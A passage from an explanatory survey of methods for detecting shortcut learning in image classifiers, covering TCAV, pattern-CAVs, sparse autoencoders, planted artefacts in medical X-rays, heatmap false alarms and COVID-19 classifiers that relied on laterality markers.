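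Heatmaps did much worse on the same question. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heatmaps for two of the networks, made with integrated gradients and one other method, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. Participants correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

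TCAV can also help explain errors in a medical classifier. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV showed that the network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. A doctor who saw this result wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

However, a TCAV score is a poor measure of how much damage a shortcut does. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues planted artefacts in three medical datasets, each in images of only one class. They report the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, which is 0 when the artefact has no consistent influence and 0.5 when it influences every prediction in the same direction.

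| Planted artefact | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it in every image | Distance of TCAV from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin lesions | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The black circle caused the largest fall in accuracy but had the lowest TCAV result, so someone using TCAV to decide which of these shortcuts to fix first would have put it last. The falls are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how common each class is in the test set.

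One likely reason is that TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities. Another is that, like a plain gradient, it can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off.

### When the direction is wrong

A CAV may not represent the intended concept. Kim and colleagues computed a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the examples. A search for shortcuts needs to avoid this confusion between a concept and the things that accompany it in photographs.

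Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues describe a more general problem. A linear classifier learns the weights that best separate the two sets, and these may differ from the change that the concept causes. Suppose a layer has two units. A band-aid adds 1 to the first unit and nothing to the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). The photograph's brightness, which is unrelated to the band-aid, adds n to both units, and n varies widely between images. Images without a band-aid have activations (n, n), and images with one have (1 + n, n).

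The first unit alone can't separate these images, because a bright image without a band-aid may have a higher value than a dark image with one. The classifier has to subtract the second unit from the first to cancel the brightness, so the CAV points along (1, −1). This can mislead in both directions:

- If the benign score is the sum of the two units, a band-aid raises it by 1, but moving along the CAV does not change it.
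- If the benign score is minus the second unit, a band-aid has no effect, but moving along the CAV always raises the score, so TCAV is 1.

Their remedy, the pattern-CAV, is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average activation of images without it. In the example, the brightness cancels out and leaves (1, 0). On three datasets with known concepts, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the usual CAV at every convolutional layer of VGG-16. The usual CAV was better at identifying which images contained the concept, so it remains the better choice for finding such images.

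They also tested TCAV on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which a single part, such as the beak or wings, defines each class. A network has to use that part, so the TCAV score should be as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-CAVs achieved this for all three networks tested. The usual CAVs did so only for ResNet-18, where every method got a perfect result even though the directions did not pick out the parts well. This may be because a ResNet computes little more than a weighted sum after its last convolutional layer, in which case almost any direction would score 0 or 1.

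The pattern-CAV can also indicate a shortcut that the network does not use. Suppose the benign score depends only on a first unit, which responds to the lesion, while a second unit responds to band-aids. Since band-aids mostly accompany benign lesions, images with them might have average activations of (0.9, 1) and images without them (0.5, 0), a difference of (0.4, 1). Moving in this direction raises the first unit's activation and therefore the benign score, so TCAV is 1 for the benign class, although the network ignores band-aids. A linear classifier could avoid this by using only the second unit to separate the two sets of images.

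Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues prove that noise does not disturb the pattern-CAV on average, but their proof assumes that the noise is independent of the concept. This assumption fails when the data contain a spurious correlation between lesion type and band-aids. It is therefore sensible to take both sets of examples from the same class, for instance benign lesions with and without band-aids.

Correcting the network is another way to check a CAV. If penalising the network for using the direction restores accuracy on images with the artefact, the direction probably represents something the network relied on. Penalising the black-circle direction raised ResNet50's accuracy on images with the circle from 0.28 to 0.76 and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. No correction raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 or EfficientNet-B0 on images with pasted band-aids. Either the networks barely relied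 on band-aids, or the corrections missed the relevant direction.

The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to images in ISIC2019. Correcting ResNet-18 with a pattern-CAV raised its accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, so the direction probably included some information about the lesions.

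### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can only test a concept that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to obtain candidate concepts without naming them first. It is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a simple form, it computes

$$z=\phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a+b),\qquad \hat a=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z$$

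Here a is the list of activations, and z is a much longer list of how strongly each dictionary entry is present. The function φ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction â as close as possible to a, while a penalty keeps most entries of z at zero.

A researcher then looks at the images that activate an entry most strongly and names the entry after what they show, such as "ruler". To test whether the network uses the entry, the researcher switches it off and measures how the output changes. Researchers have applied the same idea to text models, including a biography classifier and reward models, which score language models' answers.

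A network probably represents more concepts than it has units, so single units respond to several unrelated things. A longer list, with few entries active at a time, can give each concept its own entry, which is the reason to expect clean concepts.

But the penalty can also merge concepts that occur together, as they do in a spurious correlation. Suppose hair has the direction (1, 0) and a ruler has (0, 1), and an image contains both at strength 2, so its activations are (2, 2). The autoencoder can represent this with two entries or with one entry whose direction is (1, 1). If hair and rulers almost always appear together in the data, the penalty favours the single entry. Someone who inspects that entry will see both hair and rulers in the images and can't switch off one without the other.

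Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts. A better test is to switch off the entries that seem to represent a shortcut and compare the effect with that of switching off random entries. Nobody has a complete list of the artefacts in skin-lesion collections, so researchers often run such tests on benchmarks with a known shortcut.

### Ranking discovered concepts by the network's mistakes

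Waterbirds is one of the most common of these benchmarks. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in its training images are women.

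Overall accuracy can hide a network's reliance on the background or on gender, so researchers split the test images into the four combinations of label and cue and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the network does worst. CelebA's test set has only 180 images of blond men, compared with 9,767 of women who are not blond.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, present a method that finds such cues without labels for them. It needs only a trained network and a batch of images with ordinary class labels, including some that the network misclassifies. The method uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, writes activations as sums of learned directions, but allows no negative amounts. It takes the images that the network assigns to a class, cuts them into patches, and extracts about ten concepts from the patches'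 activations.

The ranking relies on a simple idea about mistakes. When the network misses a waterbird, the bird is still in the picture, so the missing evidence is more likely to be the water. When it wrongly reports a waterbird, the bird's features are absent, and water in the background is a likely reason. For each mistake, the method changes the activations by one step in the direction that most improves the prediction:

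$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

where L measures the error and d is the step size. It then checks which concepts the step switches on or off. The network itself does not change.

Suppose a classifier misses 10 waterbirds and falsely reports 20. If the step switches on the "water" concept in 7 of the missed cases and switches it off in 12 of the false reports, and never does the opposite, the concept's score is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as signs of a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 were mostly vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds.

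To test whether the network relied on the flagged concepts, they removed those concepts from the activations and measured accuracy again, then did the same with an equal number of random concepts. On a third benchmark, Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit usually matches the digit, they tried three batches of images for finding the concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten networks.

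| Benchmark | Before | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST, same colour rule as in training | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Colored MNIST, no colour rule | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Colored MNIST, different colour rule | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

Waterbirds is the clearest success, because removing random concepts did not help there. On CelebA, the results for random concepts varied so much between networks that the comparison is not very informative. The concepts flagged on CelebA were also only weakly related to gender. Many showed hair, apparently its shape and length, and others showed lips or eye make-up. These may be the cues the network uses, but this is hard to check with a benchmark that labels only gender.

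The method failed to improve results on the coloured digits, although colour is the simplest of the three cues. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share the same directions, so removing one damages the other. The method also never found the cue for the digit 9, which was usually grey. The network seems to have used grey as the default and not represented it strongly.

The method can also raise false alarms. On networks trained on digits without a colour rule, it still flagged one or two concepts per network on average, and removing them lowered accuracy. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would have avoided these false alarms but would also miss more real shortcuts.

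Even on Waterbirds, much of the problem remained. Methods that retrain part or all of a network using background labels reach worst-group accuracies of about 87% to 93%. Those figures are for a larger network, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the flagged concepts were only part of what the smaller network had learned from the background.

### Concepts with strong influence that rarely appear

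Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in the connections between concepts. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a network's computation across layers and not only the activations of one layer. Each concept has a vector that it adds to later layers and another vector that determines what activates it. The weight of the connection from concept s to a later concept t is

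$$w_{s\to t}=\Bigl\langle \sum_{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Bigr\rangle$$

The sum covers everything that s adds to the layers between the two concepts, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If "graffiti" adds (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) activates "freight car", the weight is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A concept that adds (−1, 2) has a weight of zero to "freight car". The transcoder's weights are the same for every image, so they describe the network in general.

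For a given class, Chen and colleagues first find the concept that most influences the class score. They then look for concepts earlier in the network that are strongly connected to it but rarely active at the same time in pictures of the class. They combine pictures from three datasets to avoid biases specific to any one of them. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts by human inspection. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often the method is wrong.

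We should expect errors because strong connections can arise by accident between unrelated concepts that share the same pathways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Such concepts would rarely be active together, so an accidental connection could look like a shortcut. To reduce this interference when they map a class's concepts, the researchers multiply each weight by how often the two concepts are active together. Removing the ten most important concepts according to these adjusted weights cut the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, from 0.60 to 0.22. Removing the top ten according to the unadjusted weights cut it only to 0.48.

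The other problem is that many shortcuts are common. Chen and colleagues treat a strongly connected concept that often accompanies the class as a cause of the right answer. Boats are usually photographed on water, so a network that recognises boats by the water could pass this test. The method is better suited to cues like band-aids, which are absent from most images but may have a large effect when present.

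They also tested whether removing background concepts improves a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds. They compared the concepts active in pictures with water backgrounds and land backgrounds, and switched off those that appeared in only one set. This requires sorting the pictures by background first. Accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71. The same procedure raised it to only 0.53 with an ordinary SAE of matched size, and to 0.56 with a newer type of SAE. Switching off random concepts lowered it to 0.22.

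This suggests that SAEs find something relevant to the shortcut but miss much of it, at least in this network. But the comparison is incomplete because the only other group reported is landbirds on land, where accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.95. A change that makes the classifier more likely to predict "waterbird" would also improve accuracy for waterbirds on land, and it would probably reduce accuracy most for landbirds on water.

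## Planted shortcuts in X-rays as a test of explanation methods

The researchers who searched for band-aids in skin photographs, or for water behind waterbirds, knew roughly which shortcut to expect, but someone who receives a finished model usually does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. Their example is an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. They trained networks to use shortcuts of this kind, so they knew the fault in advance and could check every explanation against it.

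### Networks with a known fault

The experiments used three collections of images, each with its own task: classifying X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty; grading arthritis in knee X-rays; and telling ten dog breeds apart in photographs.

In each collection, the researchers planted a cue in the images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children just before puberty but not onto those from other stages.

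A network trained on such images may or may not use the cue, so they measured reliance directly with what they call the spurious score. They take images without the cue that the network does not assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and count how many switch to that class. Write f(x) for the class that the network f predicts for image x, x + c for the same image with cue c added, and j for the cue's class:

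$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\bigl(f(x+c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

If a network assigns 200 clean X-rays to other stages, and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

The thresholds exclude everything between them, where many real shortcuts, such as the band-aids in skin photographs, probably fall. The experiments therefore cover only extreme shortcuts, which should be the easiest to detect.

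### Three comparisons

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations in three ways, which for heatmaps work as follows:

- Detection of a known cue. They take an image with the cue and compare the reliant network's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high similarity is good.
- Similarity on clean images. They compare the heatmaps of a reliant and a normal network on images without the cue, which may be all that an unsuspecting user looks at. A high similarity is bad, because nothing would alert the user.
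- False alarms. They take an image with the cue and compare the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one for a reliant network. A high similarity is bad here too, because the heatmap suggests a fault that the network doesn't have.

They measured similarity with a standard index for comparing images, which equals 1 when the images are identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

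Four attribution methods produced the heatmaps: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals as it works back from the output to the pixels). The tests also covered influence functions and TCAV, which measures whether a class score rises when the activations move towards a concept.

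### Influence functions

An influence function ranks training examples by their effect on one prediction. It estimates how the error on a test image would change if a given training example had counted slightly more. Retraining the network for each example would take far too long, so the estimate uses slopes:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here ℓ is the error, θ the network's parameters, x_t the test image and x_i the training example. The last factor is the training example's pull on the parameters. The matrix H measures the curvature of the training error, and its inverse converts the pull into a change in the parameters. The first factor gives the effect of that change on the test error.

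Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same number θ for every input, with an error of ½(θ − y)² for a true value y. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives θ = 3, their average. For a test value of 2, the slope of the error is 3 − 2 = 1, and H is also 1. The training value 6 has a slope of 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence is 3. Giving it more weight would move the prediction further from 2 and increase the test error. The training value 1 has a slope of 2 and an influence of −2, so giving it more weight would reduce the test error.

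If a network has learned to use the tag, the most influential training examples for a tagged X-ray should be other tagged X-rays. Estimates of influence can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on simpler linear models trained to imitate the networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, which is a close but imperfect match.

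### What the explanations revealed

The table gives the heatmap results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Clean images, tag network | Clean images, blur network | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

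All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture and the network relied on it, and the results for stripes were similar. For blur, no method scored above 0.35 in any of the three collections. A second table in the appendix gives much higher blur scores for what seems to be the same measure, between 0.49 and 0.92 for hand X-rays. The two sets of scores can't both be right, but the lower one fits the researchers' account that every method struggled with blur.

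The false alarms are the most damaging result for heatmaps. Normal networks hardly react to the tag, yet their heatmaps also tended to mark it. In the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of normal networks were slightly more similar to the ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag (0.76) than those of the reliant networks were (0.71), so nobody could use them to tell which network has the fault.

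Guided backpropagation looks like the best detector of a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. Earlier research found that the output of similar methods barely depends on the parameters in a network's upper layers. A method that produces nearly the same image for every network will highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

The results on clean images are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no sign of an unknown tag, but by their own scale, the heatmaps of the reliant and normal networks were only weakly similar, except with guided backpropagation. Two normal networks might differ about as much. The engineer could not use such a difference anyway, because she has only one network and no normal one to compare it with.

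TCAV did better on false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested both the planted cues and the regions a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. Testing for the tag or the stripes revealed the networks' reliance on them and raised no false alarms on normal networks, but testing for blur didn't work. The scores for the anatomical concepts alone did not differ significantly between reliant and normal networks, so a user who didn't think to test for the tag would learn nothing about it from TCAV.

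One method for automatic concept discovery cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions worked for all three cues, including blur, when the user chose a test image with the cue. The most influential training images then included a larger share with the same cue if the network relied on it than if it did not. But a common check on these rankings would have been misleading. It counts how many of the most influential examples belong to the test image's class, on the assumption that a sound model relies on similar cases. All the tagged images belong to one class, so a network that relies on the tag scores very well on it.

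### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The similarity scores may not reflect what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw dog-breed classifiers with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training examples, or, for comparison, with only the predictions. Only one of two groups was told in advance that the model might have picked up spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

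| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, reliant model | Warned, normal model | Warned, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the reliant model only when they had both the warning and TCAV scores. Those who saw only predictions gave it a 4 with or without the warning.

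But the explanations had some effect even without a warning. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the model that relied on the shortcut 3 and the normal one 4, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. A 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop anyone from deploying the model, which is why Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective. It would be more accurate to say that SmoothGrad and TCAV made people slightly more doubtful of the model that relied on the shortcut. People who saw influential examples rated both models 3, so that method did not help them tell the two apart.

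Most of these participants were not medical experts, and the task was about dogs. However, expertise may not offer much protection. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. The survey was about wrong diagnoses in general, not shortcuts.

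### Replacing the human with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret. Heatmaps, concepts and influential examples each need their own similarity measure, so scores for one type of explanation can't be compared with scores for another. The scores also lack a natural zero. In their tests, heatmaps of pure random noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap.

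The first criticism still holds, but the second may not apply to the original figures. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two random images, so the two teams evidently calculated the index differently. The index depends on settings such as the assumed range of pixel values.

The alternative that Cardozo and colleagues propose is to train a classifier to do the engineer's job. It has four steps:

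1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that do not.
2. Use 70 networks of each kind to produce explanations, and label each explanation by the kind of network it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy in the last step. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and the scale is the same for every type of explanation.

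The idea comes from information theory. Write P for the distribution of explanations from reliant networks and Q for the distribution from normal ones. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)$$

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the distributions are. If they are identical, it is 0, and the classifier loses a full bit, as with a coin toss. If they never overlap, it is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers were not good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

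They tested integrated gradients, along with one method that finds influential training examples and another that extracts concepts. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, either flat (dSprites) or in coloured 3D scenes (3dshapes). The cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture.

| Images and cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
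| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every type of explanation contained some information about the shortcut. On the 3D shapes, the classifier could identify a network that relied on the shortcut almost perfectly from one heatmap, even when the image lacked the cue and came from an unrelated class. Learning the shortcut therefore changes even these heatmaps, but Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in them, which fits the weak similarities that Adebayo and colleagues measured on clean images.

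I doubt the classifier counts as a detector of unknown shortcuts, because it learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it had to detect. An engineer who could train those networks would already know what to look for. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks with square and stripe shortcuts and test it on networks with noise shortcuts.

Another reason for caution comes from the ideal heatmaps that Cardozo and colleagues constructed by hand. When the image lacks the cue and belongs to another class, these heatmaps are by design the same for both kinds of network, and the classifier scored 0.49 on them, as it should. Its near-perfect score on the real heatmaps must therefore come from something the ideal heatmaps lack, perhaps a general trace that the altered training data leaves in a network.

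### Which methods respond to the artefact

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found large differences between explanation methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted one of three artefacts: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area at the bottom of the image. They added the artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the X-rays that showed the disease, and to none of the others. At 100%, the networks scored almost perfectly on test images with the same artefact.

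They then selected up to 100 images for which adding the artefact changed the prediction. For these images, they measured how many of the artefact's pixels were in the explanation's top 10% by importance, and how much the explanation changed when they removed the artefact.

SHAP did best among the methods that explain an already trained network. It was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. The version tested scores whole patches of the image, and a patch can easily cover a small tag but not a long thin line. The two gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, both did badly. Guided backpropagation scored similarly whether or not the training images contained the artefact, which agrees with the false alarms in the earlier experiments.

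Attri-Net struck the best balance. This network first produces a map of the evidence for each disease, then bases its diagnosis on those maps. It was the only method that marked the bright lines in a way people could understand. But it can't explain an existing network, because developers have to build their classifier this way from the start.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network, which seems reasonable for small, visible artefacts. However, their evaluation used only images where they already knew the artefact changed the prediction. They did not test whether anyone would find the artefact without being told about it, and they name studies with human users as the next step.

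### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A more recent experiment suggests that false alarms are a serious problem for gradient-based heatmaps and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

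The networks from the first setting learned the shortcut. The chance that they gave a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 on test images with the same pattern to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. For networks from the second setting, it was about 0.89 however the watermarks were distributed.

Clark and colleagues then compared five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two variants of LRP. They measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been tied to one animal in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network.

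Some of this importance may be justified. Networks trained without watermarks performed worse on test images with watermarks, so the watermarks affected their output. A network from the second setting may also need to process the watermark to ignore it. But the methods gave watermarks much less importance when the researchers coded bright pixels with small numbers instead of large ones, and this change should not affect a method that measures what a network has learned.

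Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier successes of attribution, specifically mentioning the copyright tag on the horse photographs. They used the same LRP settings as the horse study. That study's result probably still holds, because it was based on adding and removing the tag as well as on the heatmap.

### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

The positive and negative results mostly concern different tasks. An earlier study by Adebayo and other colleagues found that many attribution methods could detect a spurious background in pictures of birds and dogs, but the researchers already knew about the background. Sun and colleagues also tested known artefacts. For users who already suspect a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain it, for the class it might indicate.

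However, a user who suspects that a network relies on a cue like the tag hardly needs an explanation to confirm it. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and calculate the spurious score, which is how the researchers knew which networks relied on it. Unlike the heatmaps, this test doesn't flag normal networks.

Explanations are more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut when nobody can edit the cue. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but doctors can't reliably see how, so they have no known cue to paste into other scans. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare three networks in such cases: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. They divide the scans into regions, rank the regions by importance in each heatmap, and combine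 the rankings across the whole test set.

If the tested network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's more than the task alone would explain. Suppose the tested network ranks four regions 1, 2, 3, 4, the sex predictor ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, and the balanced network ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2. The tested network's rank correlation is then 0.8 with the sex predictor and −0.8 with the balanced network, which would be a strong warning sign.

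In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations varied with how closely the attribute and the label were linked in the training data. They are only indirect evidence that a network relies on the attribute, because two networks can use the same region in different ways. The method also requires someone to name the attribute and label the images for it.

Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, but possible. The clean-image comparison is a severe test because it assumes that the user never explains an image containing the cue. In the hand X-rays, the tag was on every training image of one class, so an engineer who looked through explanations for that class would soon see it. Grouping heatmaps revealed the unsuspected aeroplane borders in this way. The engineer would still have to recognise the tag as irrelevant and then test it on other X-rays, since a normal network's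 heatmap might highlight it too. If the cue were a blurred background, she would probably not notice it.

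## Auditing data and subgroups in chest X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers accidentally built a fault into real classifiers similar to the one created by deliberately adding hospital tags to X-rays in the planted-shortcut experiments. They took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positive images from negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks would learn.

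### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Their first collection imitated the data used for the published classifiers. Its 408 positive images came from an online repository that gathers figures from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. All the images in the second collection came from the Valencia region of Spain, which made it seem safer, but the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, the 96,270 negative images came from only one, and the two sets covered different periods.

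DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on held-back images from its own collection (the internal test) and on images from the other collection (the external test). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. Internal AUCs were above 0.99 for both collections, but external AUCs were only 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

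The researchers checked whether the gap arose because the task itself had changed, which would be less worrying. Images in scientific papers may show clearer signs of disease than those of ordinary patients with a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. Using simpler networks did not improve the results either.

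To find the cues, they made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers (letters that identify the patient's left or right side). The planted-shortcut experiments showed that heatmaps can highlight a conspicuous marker that the network ignores, so these results needed checking.

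The researchers also trained two generative networks. One, G, turns a negative X-ray x into an image that looks positive, and the other, F, turns a positive X-ray y into one that looks negative. Each learns by trying to fool a further network that tells generated images from real ones. That alone would allow G to produce any convincing positive X-ray, whatever image it started from, so the training also penalises changes that F cannot undo, and vice versa:

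$$L_{\mathrm{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1$$

Comparing an image before and after the change shows what distinguishes the two kinds of X-ray. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a real infection might, but they also added or removed laterality markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the changed images to the opposite class. Because the generators made all these changes at once, this test can't show how much the markers mattered compared with the lungs.

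Swapping only the markers between a positive and a negative image gives a clearer answer. In one pair, the swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to about even. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's log odds by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's log odds by more.

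Another edit moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images. The log odds rose by about 6.5, although the prediction stayed clearly negative. These edits are direct evidence that the networks relied on markers and on the patient's position. But the numbers come from individual images, so they don't measure the average effect.

### Why a second hospital is not enough

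Testing a classifier at another hospital is a common safeguard, and here it revealed a serious problem. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that a good result there would not have ruled out shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals.

Suppose that at two hospitals, 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others have X-rays taken from front to back, and the rest have them taken from back to front. A classifier that recognised only this direction, and used nothing from the lungs, would have an AUC of 0.80 at both hospitals, which is higher than either external result above.

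Networks can easily learn such cues. Those trained to recognise X-ray direction or the patient's sex reached an AUC of at least 0.949, even on the collection they were not trained on. The difference in patient position between positive and negative images also appeared in both collections.

They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, since about half of the performance disappeared in the external test and shared shortcuts probably account for some of the rest. But they did not measure how much, so the exact share due to genuine signs is unknown.

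### Testing the data before training a classifier

An audit can also start with the data. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a way to test whether a single image property predicts the label. They studied sharpness and contrast, which depend on a hospital's equipment and are hard to judge by eye. Their method has four steps:

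1. Take 46,894 chest X-rays with no abnormal findings and divide them randomly into two equal groups.
2. Change the sharpness of one group and train a network to tell the groups apart. No image shows disease, so the network can only learn to detect sharpness.
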